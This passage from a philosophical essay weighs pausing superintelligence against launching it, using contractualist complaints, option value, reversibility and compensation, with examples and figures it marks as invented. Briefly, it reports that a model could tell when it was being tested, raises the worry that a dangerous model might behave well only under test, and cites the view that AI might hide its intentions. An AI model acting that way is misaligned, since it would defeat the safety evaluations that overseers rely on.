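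The reason is that selfish people lose more by waiting, since each of them might die next year from causes such as heart disease that don't threaten humanity as a whole. Suppose the risk from AI is again 10%, falling by a tenth each year, and that superintelligence would remove other dangers that carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year (an invented figure). If the aim is only to give humanity the best chance of surviving, people should wait about 22 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. With the same starting risk, maximizing existing people's life expectancy justified a wait of only four or five years, and Bostrom's model justified none.

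More than a billion people would die during those 22 years, and some of them might have lived if the launch had come sooner. In 2025 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who favour delay for the sake of the distant future are willing to sacrifice people alive today, and that their reason is weaker than they think. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end everything of value on Earth, but AIs that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of their own. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible, and doesn't care which species has it, can't assume that this future would be worse than a human one. Barnett suspects the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species as such. Without that preference, he thinks, the main question is whether the risk is acceptable to people now alive, and those who put the risk fairly low, say below 15%,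 have good reason to want AI sooner.

He has found a gap in some utilitarian arguments for delay, though he allows that someone could fill it, for example by showing that the AIs would have no morally valuable experiences. But his opponents need not be strict utilitarians. They could appeal instead to Cohen's reason for conserving what is already valuable. Someone who wants there to be people after him is like a man who hopes his children will inherit the farm. If they were murdered, he wouldn't be consoled to learn that the murderers looked after the farm well.

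Barnett's conclusion about people now alive doesn't follow either, because a figure such as 15% is the total risk, and a pause should be judged by how much of that risk it would remove. If a year's delay cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save 82 million existing people in expectation, while at most 62 million would die because AI came later. If it cut the risk only to 9.9%, it would save 8 million. That is far fewer than would die from the delay if AI were about to end all disease, but more than would die from it if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths.

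## Whose complaint is stronger, before and after the outcome is known?

A government can use expected totals to estimate how many people a policy would save or lose, but no single person bears the total loss. Deciding who has the stronger complaint requires comparing people one at a time. The best-developed theory that does this is *contractualism*, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

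A person rejects a principle by raising a complaint against it, and her rejection is reasonable only if the alternatives wouldn't burden somebody else much more. Complaints don't add up across people, so many small ones can't outweigh a large one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells an example of Scanlon's in which Jones has an accident in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. He is getting very painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so his rescuers shouldn't wait until the match ends.

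If AI could offer only better entertainment, comparing the complaints would be as easy as it is in Jones's case. But people may die whether developers proceed or pause, and before the outcome is known, each person has only a chance of dying. So the theory needs a way to measure the strength of a complaint about a chance of death.

### A vaccine and a trapped miner

An *ex ante complaint* depends on someone's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a harm counts for less if it is unlikely. An *ex post complaint* depends on the harm a person actually suffers, however unlikely it was. Scanlon originally compared ex post complaints. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) argued for comparing ex ante complaints instead, and two of his cases show how different the answers can be.

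In one thought experiment, a virus will kill a million children unless the authorities give them all the same vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand will die. Vaccine 1 is better ex post (after the outcome is known), because a child who dies under Vaccine 2 has lost far more than any child loses under Vaccine 1. Vaccine 2 is better ex ante (before the outcome is known), because most parents would choose a one in a thousand chance of death for their own child over certain paralysis of a leg.

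Frick defends Vaccine 2 by imagining that only one child, Clara, is ill. Anyone who cared only about her good would give her Vaccine 2, even knowing that she might be unlucky. The same is true of every other child, so the authorities could tell each family that Vaccine 2 was the best choice for their child at the time. Rüger (2018) rejects this view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* but admits to finding the argument "very seductive". The argument works only while nobody knows which children will die. If tests had already identified a thousand children whom Vaccine 2 couldn't help, each of them could object that choosing it meant certain death for them, and Frick would switch to Vaccine 1.

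In the other case, a miner called Gareth is trapped underground. The available money can pay either for his rescue or for safety improvements that would cut 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Ex ante, Gareth faces almost certain death without rescue, while the improvements would lower each other miner's risk by only two percentage points, so he has the strongest complaint and should get the money. Ex post, by Frick's reckoning, rescuing Gareth results in two preventable deaths among the other miners. Each of those two loses as much as Gareth would have, and two such complaints outweigh one. Rüger replies that this treats an average as a certainty, because the chance of at least two preventable deaths is only about 60%.

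### Twenty-five and eighty

In an example with invented numbers, launching superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and a five-year pause reduces that risk to 5%. A successful launch ends ageing and disease, so anyone who survives until then can expect a very long life.

A healthy woman of 25 has a 0.1% chance of dying in any year. If developers launch now, she has a 10% chance of being killed. If they wait, she has a 0.5% chance of dying during the pause and then faces the 5% risk from the later launch, for a total of about 5.5%, so she objects to launching now. Suppose the old man with the failing heart, who is 80, has a one in eight chance of dying each year. A launch now would also give him a 10% chance of death, but if developers wait, he has a 49% chance of dying during the pause, and about 51% once the later launch is included, so he objects to the pause.

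For someone whose yearly chance of dying is *m*, the chance of dying if developers wait is

1 − 0.95(1 − *m*)<sup>5</sup>.

This exceeds 10% when *m* is above about 1.1%, roughly the risk that people in their sixties face in rich countries. Anyone at greater risk would do better with an immediate launch.

The old man's complaint is much stronger. The pause raises his chance of dying by about 41 percentage points, while launching now raises hers by 4.5. In the Covid lockdowns, the positions of the generations were reversed. John and Curran (2021) report that supporters of lockdowns claimed they greatly reduced illness and death. Covid mostly killed the old, so young people gave up their liberty largely for other people's sake. A pause could require some old people to give up much more than that for the young.

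But this result depends on AI ending ageing. Suppose a successful launch only adds some years to each person's life, and we measure the complaints in expected years of life. Without AI, the man has about 7.5 years left and the woman about 60.

| What a successful launch brings | His complaint against the pause | Her complaint against launching now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 extra year | None: the pause is slightly better for him | 3.0 years |
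| 5 extra years | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 extra years | 3.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 20 extra years | 7.7 years | 3.9 years |
| An end to ageing (about 1,400 years of life) | 574 years | 68 years |

In the row for ten extra years, launching now gives the man a 90% chance of 17.5 years, or 15.8 on average. Waiting gives him about 3.6 years during the pause and a 49% chance of another 17.5 afterwards, or 12.2 on average in total. His complaint against waiting is the difference between the two averages, about 3.6 years.

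His complaint disappears if AI would add less than about 16 months to his life, because that gain is too small to justify an immediate 10% risk of losing the years he already has. If AI would add less than about ten years, her complaint is stronger than his. She objects to launching now in every row, since she loses very little by waiting and the wait halves the risk from the launch. So someone who compares ex ante complaints should favour this pause if AI will bring only modest medical progress, and oppose it if AI will end ageing.

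### One man against eight billion

None of this depends on how many people are in the old man's position. If AI would end ageing, his complaint would be the strongest even if he were the only person on Earth whom the pause would hurt, and eight billion complaints of 4.5 points each couldn't outweigh it. Developers should then take, for his sake alone, an extra five-point risk of killing everyone.

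The same thing happens with the trapped miner. If a million other people work in the mine, improving safety instead of rescuing Gareth would save 20,000 lives on average, but he still has the strongest ex ante complaint. Frick accepts that this goes too far, and suggests that other considerations, such as the much greater loss of life, should override the theory. In the AI example, a later launch lowers the risk to billions of people by five percentage points, so by Frick's reasoning, such considerations might well override the old man's complaint.

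The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that comparing complaints one by one could fail even when the outcomes are certain. In one of his cases, a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 unless someone helps them. A helper can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including her, live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option and everyone else would lose five under the first, so the comparison favours helping Blue alone, a conclusion Parfit considered clearly false.

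One could respond by letting numbers count whenever the theory gives an unacceptable answer. Rüger objects that this is ad hoc and leaves the theory with little to do. That is a serious problem if contractualism is meant to settle every question about what people owe each other, but less so if the aim is to find out what each person can complain of. John (2014) takes a similar view in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, which examines the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations even if it can't supply a whole ethics of risk. A government that paused AI could therefore admit that the old man had the strongest complaint and still think it right to protect everybody else.

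### After the outcome

Once the outcome is known, the largest complaints on each side seem equally strong. A woman killed in an AI catastrophe has lost her life, and so has a man who dies in the third year of a pause when an earlier launch would have saved him.

But the two deaths can't both happen. If developers launch now and everyone dies, nobody has died waiting. If they wait, nobody dies from an early launch, and people may never find out whether it would have been safe. So breaking the tie requires comparing people in different possible histories.

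Judged by probability, the patient has the stronger complaint. In the example, an immediate launch has a 90% chance of success, so the pause will very likely lead to the death of someone AI would have saved. An immediate launch has a 10% chance of killing anyone, and the pause would only reduce that to 5%.

Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie. Suppose the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. If she tosses a coin, each of the five can object that she is choosing as she would if there were one swimmer on each rock, as though his life made no difference. Some philosophers doubt that this is really an individual's complaint, but most people agree that she should save the five. A catastrophe now would kill about 8.2 billion people, whereas about 300 million would die during a five-year pause at today's death rate.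 So numbers strongly favour the pause if one ignores probability.

Taking probability into account makes the result much closer. Launching now leads to about 820 million expected deaths, compared with about 700 million if the launch follows the pause, including those who die waiting. The pause is still better, but the calculation now adds up deaths across people, which the theory was meant to avoid. Using numbers only to break exact ties would be even stranger. In another of Parfit's cases, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. If numbers matter only when complaints are exactly equal, one extra day of agony for one person outweighs almost a hundred years of it for each of a million people.

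How each person died could also break the tie. Contractualists let people object to how a principle treats them as well as to how badly off it leaves them. For example, a man may object to a rule that denies him a benefit because of his race, even if a lottery would also have denied it to him. The woman killed by AI can say that developers killed her, while disease killed the patient and the government at most prevented his rescue. This favours the pause if doing harm needs more justification than preventing a rescue. But the patient can also object to how the government treated him. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, suggests that Gareth could complain of more than his death, because people left him underground after assuring one another that they would help in an emergency. The patient could make a similar complaint if the state had forbidden others to help him.

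The last tie-breaker, the number of years lost, favours a woman killed at 25 over a man who dies waiting at 83, unless AI would have ended ageing. Contractualists don't agree on the order of these tie-breakers, so a tie between the largest complaints may leave people disagreeing about AI much as they did before.

### Too strict and too lax

Comparing complaints ex post, once the outcome is known, threatens to forbid almost everything. Suppose a careful driver accidentally kills a pedestrian, Bob. Bob benefited from other people's driving for years, but he would have been better off overall if driving had been banned. His complaint seems to outweigh anyone's complaint about having to walk. A large city will almost certainly have someone like Bob, so driving would have to stop. Elizabeth Ashford raised a similar problem about aviation. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*,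 concludes that the principles contractualists use to avoid adding up harms either add them up under another name or, if extended to ordinary risky conduct, "would rule out all action".

This strictness supports opponents of an immediate launch less than one might expect, because somebody would also die under a pause. If one fatal complaint were enough to rule out a policy, neither launching nor pausing would be allowed, just as neither was when everyone had a veto.

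Judging complaints ex ante makes it easier to justify permitting driving, since Bob's prospects were good when he set out, but it still rules out some risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern technology and lives under a flight path until falling debris kills him. Jeb had a complaint even beforehand, because he faced a risk and expected no benefit. The farmer in Malawi would be in the same position if the benefits of AI were never going to reach him. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that ex ante contractualism suits only a small set of stylised cases.

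Other philosophers think the ex ante version permits too much. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagines a hundred labourers about to work in a field with an unexploded mine, which will seriously injure one of them unless it is removed. Only you can remove it, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of suffering it. Your certain pneumonia therefore gives you a stronger ex ante complaint than any labourer has, so the ex ante version permits you to stay in bed.

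In an example from Rüger, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he fires at the one box made of ordinary glass, he kills the hostage inside. If he fires at the 25 boxes made of stronger glass, the bullets miss but the splinters disfigure the people inside. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, you should obviously protect her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. On a scale where full health is 10, disfigurement is 9.5 and death is 0, letting him shoot the weak box gives each hostage an expected 9.62, while the other option gives each 9.52. So it is in everyone's ex ante interest to let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger thinks that making the boxes opaque shouldn't make the killing permissible. Joe Horton argued more generally in 2017 that trying to minimise the strongest complaint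 leads to implausible results under risk, whether one measures complaints before or after the outcome.

Steuwer's answer keeps part of the ex ante approach. Suppose that dust will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is. He argues that this person already has a full complaint against releasing the dust, because the uncertainty is only about her name, which doesn't affect how badly off she is.

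This could change the complaints about an AI pause. Some people who seem healthy today have an undetected cancer that will kill them within five years. On ordinary ex ante reasoning, a 25-year-old among them objects to an immediate launch because nobody knows she is ill. On Steuwer's view, she already has a very strong complaint against the pause. The same reasoning doesn't strengthen anyone's complaint against launching, because the uncertainty there is about whether the AI will kill people, not which people it will kill.

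### All or none

An extinction risk also differs from the risk of driving because everybody dies together or nobody does. Steuwer brings out the difference with three ways of averting a disaster, each of which gives 40 million Californians a one in 40 million chance of death:

- *Wheel*: a giant roulette wheel selects exactly one Californian to die.
- *Guns*: a separate gun points at each person and fires at random, so there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies.
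- *Gas*: there is a one in 40 million chance that a gas becomes poisonous and kills all of them.

The expected number of deaths is one in each case. The government could instead avert the disaster in a way that would certainly cause one man, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg.

With the wheel, somebody is certain to die, so a person who compares complaints ex post can count that unknown victim's complaint in full and sacrifice Bob's leg. This doesn't work with the gas, because whoever ends up worst off has only a one in 40 million chance of dying, the same as everybody else. If complaints can't be added together, Bob's is stronger in the gas case, both ex ante and ex post.

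An AI catastrophe that kills everyone is like the gas, but with a 10% chance of happening. A pause is more like the wheel, because some patients will almost certainly die during it, even if nobody knows which ones. Ex post reasoning therefore strengthens the complaint against a pause but not the complaint against launching.

In a world of 8.2 billion healthy 25-year-olds who face the same risks as in the earlier example, everyone has better prospects with the pause. But about 41 million of them will die during it, and there is a 90% chance that an immediate launch would have saved them. If we count the complaint of each person who dies waiting at 90% of full strength and everyone's complaint against launching at 10%, developers should launch now, even though nobody would want them to.

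Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that policymakers should sometimes choose a policy that gives each person slightly worse prospects if it makes those who end up worst off much better off. Their reasoning fits the opaque boxes. You already know that you would protect the person in the weak box if you could see who it was, so you should do so now. The reasoning is harder to apply to extinction. With full information, you would launch the AI if it was going to work and wait if it was going to kill everyone. Since you don't know which it will do, you can't tell what you would decide.

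The gas example also shows the greatest weakness of comparing complaints one at a time. Each person's complaint is equally strong whether the gas might kill eight people or eight billion. Anyone who thinks the second case is much worse must count how many people could die.

### Three compromises

James Lenman's proposal, as Suikkanen explains it, lets people object after the outcome is known, but only to what the person who acted could have understood themselves to be doing at the time. If an AI system killed everyone, the victims' complaint would be that developers had knowingly taken a 10% risk, not that developers had knowingly killed them. If a patient died because of a pause, his complaint would be that the government had known that some people might die waiting.

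Lenman also wants to explain why people judge two ambulance policies differently, an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Many people think a city may let ambulances speed even if this kills one pedestrian for every five patients it saves. But they don't think it may forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see, even if stopping would mean the five patients die. A general pause on AI resembles the speeding policy, since legislators don't know whom it will harm. Stopping a doctor from giving a finished treatment to a patient in front of her is closer to driving into the pedestrian. This is another reason to exempt medical systems that endanger nobody else.

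Rahul Kumar measures risk by how often a harm happens to people of a certain kind, starting with the general population and then allowing for narrower groups. For AI, the choice of group affects which option people would object to. At today's death rate, an average person has about an 8.5% chance of dying if the launch is five years from now, against 10% if it is now, and so would object to launching now. People of 80 with failing hearts have a 51% chance of dying if they wait, and so would object to the pause. It is hard to see why their narrower group shouldn't count, because anyone might be in that position.

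Contractualists can also try to answer Jeb by considering principles that cover many activities. He gains nothing from aeroplanes, but he gains from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals and impose small risks on others. The farmer in Malawi also has reason to accept a principle that allows this, but the principle would justify an AI launch only if the risk was small. The argument also assumes that gains and losses even out over many activities. Superintelligence might be launched only once, so someone who loses from the timing may never benefit from a later launch.

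Suikkanen adds to each person's ex post complaint an objection to the risk that person faced. A child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2 can complain of her death and of having faced a 0.1% risk of it. A child who receives Vaccine 1 can complain of his paralysed leg and of having faced certain paralysis. If the objection to facing certain paralysis is strong enough, Vaccine 2 is still preferable. On this view, a victim of an immediate AI launch could complain of death and of having faced a 10% risk of it, while the old man who died waiting could complain of death and of having faced a 51% risk.

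That seems to favour the old man, but using the average person's risk would favour the victim of the launch. The result also depends on how much weight the risk itself gets. Suikkanen points out that some version of his view will match whatever verdicts turn out to be right. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means that people must know how much a risk matters before they can use the view to decide between launching and waiting.

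### People who will never exist

On Scanlon's theory, future people can have complaints. If a company builds a power plant that will leak radiation in a century, the people it poisons could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this, even though none of them is alive now. But extinction would leave no future people to complain.

In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to four possible objections to extinction: that it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain and death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two give anyone a complaint, because never being born can't harm anyone. If she is right, a contractualist can't outweigh the old man's complaint against a pause by appealing to the billions of people who might have lived.

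Some acts seem wrong even though they make nobody worse off. In one of Parfit's cases, Mary can have a healthy child if she waits until summer, but she prefers to have a child in winter, who will have serious ailments but a life worth living. The summer child would be a different person, so the winter child can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, and the summer child never exists. Mary still seems to do something wrong. Contractualists may reply that she shows too little respect for her future child, whoever that turns out to be. This reply is harder to apply to extinction, because Mary will have a child, whereas after extinction there would be no future people.

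It is easier to say who could complain if AI permanently takes control and leaves people alive. Those born later probably wouldn't have existed had humanity kept control, since different people would have met and had different children. None of them could say that they would have been better off if developers had waited. But they could object that developers had shown too little respect for whoever would have to live under AI control. So on this theory, future people could complain of a catastrophe that left humanity alive and powerless, but not of one that killed everybody. Scanlon means the theory to cover only what people owe to each other, so a contractualist can still think that losing all future generations would be terrible, even if no one could complain of it.

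## Can either imposition be reversed or compensated?

A government that pauses AI by mistake can lift the pause, but nobody can undo an extinction. Supporters of a pause often cite this difference, arguing that a pause leaves open the choice of whether to launch.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. Suppose you are about to buy a house, and a surveyor can check the foundations next week. Even if you will probably buy it anyway, waiting has value because you might learn that the house is sinking.

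### What waiting can buy

In this example with invented numbers, AI has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Launching safe AI now is worth 100. Launching it later is worth only 80, because some people die before then and the rest wait for the benefits. A catastrophe is worth −400.

| Choice | If AI is safe (90%) | If AI is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
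| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch now | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing, launch anyway | 80 | −400 | 32 |
| Wait, learn the truth, launch only if safe | 80 | 0 | 72 |

Launching now is a better bet than never launching, but waiting to find out whether the launch is dangerous is better still. The delay lowers the payoff by 18 on average, while being able to cancel a dangerous launch raises it by 40. This advantage depends entirely on learning something during the pause, so a government that pauses, learns nothing and then allows the launch does worse than one that never paused.

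Real tests will be imperfect. If safe AI always passes but dangerous AI also passes half the time, waiting is worth 52, barely more than launching now. If dangerous AI passes more than 55% of the time, launching now is better. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model could detect around half the time that researchers were testing it. A dangerous model with that ability might behave well only during tests.

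Bostrom models weaker tests, in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk. Passing one test raises the chance that it is the safer kind from 50% to 83%. If the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, passing raises that chance only to 53%. Bostrom concludes that once tests can provide information, people should choose a policy that responds to the results instead of a fixed launch date. He adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. Rodriguez's account of Astra suggests they may not be. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, but released the model even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

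The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people would learn much during a pause. In *This Time Is Always Different*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that most of what we know about AI comes from experience with it. But a pause on building more capable systems would leave researchers free to study the existing ones, which they are far from understanding. His objection is stronger against a long pause, because researchers may eventually have little left to learn from existing systems about more capable ones.

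### Reversible for whom?

Lifting a pause lets developers resume work, but it can't bring back anyone who died in the meantime. This is easy to miss in the example because those deaths are included in the fall from 100 to 80. For the old man with the failing heart, the value may fall from 100 to 0. If AI would have saved him, the pause is as irreversible for him as extinction would be.

Both courses can do irreversible harm, but a society that regrets a pause can end it and stop adding to the harm. After an extinction, nobody is left to regret anything. If AI permanently takes control and leaves people alive, they may regret it for centuries without being able to reverse it.

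Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a way to make even the deaths reversible. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise dying people to have their brains preserved in the hope that future medicine can revive them. They think this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would, without endangering anyone else. But nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, and their comparison depends on their view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at 10% could reasonably prefer the AI. Preservation is worth offering to patients who want it, but it isn't a good reason to stop counting their deaths as losses.

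### Pauses that never end

A pause also loses its option value if it turns into a ban. In the example, waiting is worth 72 only if the pause ends once people learn that AI is safe. Launching now is better if the chance that the pause never ends is above about 31%.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. A restriction that ended after fifteen years could count. His estimate is not comparable to the 31%, because it does not measure how often a short pause becomes permanent.

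Some of the pauses in Barnett's historical examples were temporary, and others became permanent. Biologists voluntarily halted recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon resumed it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. He also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which a treaty made lasting in 1963. This is a poor example of a pause that nobody could lift, because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961. The cases are good evidence that a temporary halt can become permanent, but a few chosen examples can't show how often that happens. A permanent halt isn't always a mistake either, since few people want atmospheric nuclear tests to resume.

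Barnett's explanation of how an AI pause might become permanent is more worrying than his examples. He doubted that developers could prove a system safe within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* says that governments can prevent an endless pause by stating when development may resume, which it says should be when building provably safe AI has become possible. That condition is clear, but if Barnett is right, developers are unlikely to meet it for decades. It would be safer to let the law expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it, so that people who wanted to prolong the pause had to defend it again.

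Hanson claims that committees with the power to wait until a change seems good have typically blocked it indefinitely. He gives no cases, and drug regulators are a counterexample. The FDA eventually approved the drug it had kept from Abigail Burroughs. Still, a drug agency judges one product at a time, and approving a bad one wouldn't kill everyone, so an AI regulator might be much slower to say yes.

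In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that AI development would fail to restart for an extremely long time after a pause. She compares worrying about this to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put you out in case you can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. This is a good answer to the fear that people will lose interest, but a weaker one to the fear that an agency or a frightened public will keep blocking a restart.

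The falling cost of AI also makes a permanent pause less likely. Barnett expects training advanced AI to eventually become very cheap, so a lasting ban would require something like a global police state. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. These incentives would tend to end the pause, though a government might try to resist them with more surveillance. He fears that the resulting distrust, which would also be hard to reverse, would outlast the ban.

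A supporter who wants to make a pause hard to lift can't also defend it on the grounds that it is easy to reverse. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes, would stop frontier development for a couple of years. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) describes a global pause that would ideally last decades, and that people might "fortify" so that it could last indefinitely.

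### Starting again

Even if governments were willing to lift a pause, AI development might be hard to restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on the falling cost of computing and on a surge of investment. The surge depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress. From this, wolajacy concludes that this may be the best chance humanity will ever have to build superintelligence.

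The essay's main opening evidence is that investors took fright at the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, who lost his position as head of the chip company Nvidia. This shows that investors are nervous, but not that markets never recover. *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, points out that the data centres would still be there after a bust, as cheap internet cables were after the dot-com crash. The essay also accepts that computing would keep getting cheaper. PauseAI quotes an estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the computing for a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in ten years. The essay gives a reason to expect a long delay, but no reason to think that nobody would ever try again.

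Cheaper computing raises the opposite worry, which researchers call an *overhang*. If hardware improved throughout a ten-year pause, developers could use sixteen times as much computing power for the same money when the pause ended. AI might then advance too fast for safety work to keep up. In the example, a restart that added about 4.6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe would cancel the advantage of waiting. The hardware trend has been measured, but the dangerous leap is conjecture, because nobody has halted frontier AI for years and then restarted it. The two worries also partly offset each other, because the more a pause damages investment in AI, the less money there will be for a sudden leap when it ends.

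PauseAI would prevent an overhang by pausing relevant hardware improvements too. More than two dozen researchers proposed a more detailed version in October 2026. Members of the group explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would gradually retire the older chips. One of the group, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, suggests a halt of perhaps ten years in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. These hardware limits would make a sudden restart much less likely, but they would also make the pause harder to reverse, since factories would have to start making the old chips again before large training runs could resume.

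A company can reverse its own pause more easily. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which a company resumes training if its rivals don't stop too. During the pause, it moves staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, which also prevents much of the loss of momentum. But a pause that one company can end whenever it likes may achieve little. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's six-week delay, argues that nobody outside the company can check when training was due to start or when it does.

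Governments could also prepare for a pause without starting one. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, saying that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support work on the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, favour preparations that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. While governments prepared, patients would lose almost nothing, but everyone would still be exposed to the risk. The tools would also be useless if governments waited too long to use them.

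### Nozick's price for safety

When people can't undo a loss, they often try to pay for it. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her and asks whether others should be free to cross it as long as they compensate her fully afterwards.

He gives several reasons why they shouldn't. If anyone could break your arm as long as he compensated you, you and your neighbours would still be afraid, and nobody would compensate the neighbours whose arms were never broken. The rule would also give all the profit to the person who crosses the boundary. If he had needed your agreement first, you could have bargained for a share, whereas full compensation only puts you back where you started. And some injuries can't be fully compensated, so a rule that allowed them only with full compensation would in practice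 forbid them.

Nozick would also allow some risky acts. He discusses an epileptic whom other people forbid to drive, although he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. Driving is a normal activity, and the man is seriously disadvantaged without it. Nozick's *principle of compensation* therefore requires the people who gain safety from the prohibition to make up for the disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis. If taxis cost him £4,000 a year and a car would have cost £3,000, they might owe him the £1,000 difference. But they owe nothing to a man whom they forbid to play Russian roulette on others, because nobody needs to do that to live a normal life.

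By these standards, developers can't justify the risk of extinction by promising to pay for the damage, because the dead can't receive money and nobody would be left to pay it. The better health and greater wealth that AI might bring everyone couldn't compensate the victims either, because those benefits would arrive only if the catastrophe didn't happen.

A developer could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose everyone would accept a 10% chance of death for $100,000, an invented and probably low figure. Paying everyone would cost $820 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Many people would refuse at any price, and no sum would make the risk acceptable for the five-year-old girl if her parents said no.

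### What a pausing state would owe

If the risk is high, Nozick's principle entitles developers to little compensation. Building frontier AI isn't a normal part of most people's lives, so forbidding it is more like forbidding someone to play Russian roulette on others than like forbidding an epileptic to drive. A state might still help engineers find other work, as it might help miners when a pit closes. If the risk is as low as LeCun thinks, the comparison with Russian roulette fails, but the main reason for the pause fails too.

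Users would have a claim to compensation if a government took away the AI systems they already rely on, because using a chatbot has become a normal activity. But most pause proposals would leave those systems in use, so the claim would rarely arise.

Nozick's principle fits patients less well, because he was writing about people who are forbidden to do something risky themselves, while patients would lose a treatment that somebody else might have found. But the reason behind the principle still applies to them. Seeking treatment is as normal as driving, and a pause would make patients worse off to make others safer. It seems fair that the people made safer should compensate the patients.

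Neither a state nor a developer could compensate people after their deaths. A state that paused AI also couldn't identify the patients AI would have saved, so it would have to help seriously ill people as a group. But unlike the victims of an extinction, these patients would be alive during the pause, and there would be taxpayers to pay for their care. The state could fund research into heart disease and ageing, give hospitals free access to existing AI, and pay for brain preservation for anyone who wanted it. An average contribution of $20 a year from the world's 8.2 billion people would raise $164 billion a year, though the farmer in Malawi might fairly ask richer people to pay his share.

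None of this would fully compensate a man who died waiting for a cure. But it would reduce the number of such deaths and weaken the complaint that the government had sacrificed him and offered him nothing. A state that imposed a pause without doing any of it would be much harder to defend.

### Suing a company that has killed everyone

Liability law makes people pay for the harm they cause, which also gives them a reason to be careful. Hanson would use it modestly to deter the worse AI scenarios, and Barnett is sympathetic to making AI companies buy liability insurance. Either policy would let development continue while making developers bear more of its costs.

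Compensation could work well for ordinary accidents. If an AI agent hacked a hospital, a court could order the developer to pay, and insurers might charge careless companies more. But no company can pay more than it has. Nvidia's value reached $5.7 trillion, according to The Indian Express, which is about $700 for each person alive.

Limited assets also weaken deterrence. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can make $50 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, four times the profit, so releasing the model is a bad idea. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it still has an expected gain of $40 billion.

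Compulsory insurance would solve this problem if an insurer could cover the full $20 trillion, because it would have to charge at least $200 billion and the company would drop the model. But no insurer has $20 trillion. Insurers can cover house fires because few insured houses burn down in any year, so the premiums from the others pay for the losses. They can't cover a disaster that strikes all their customers at once.

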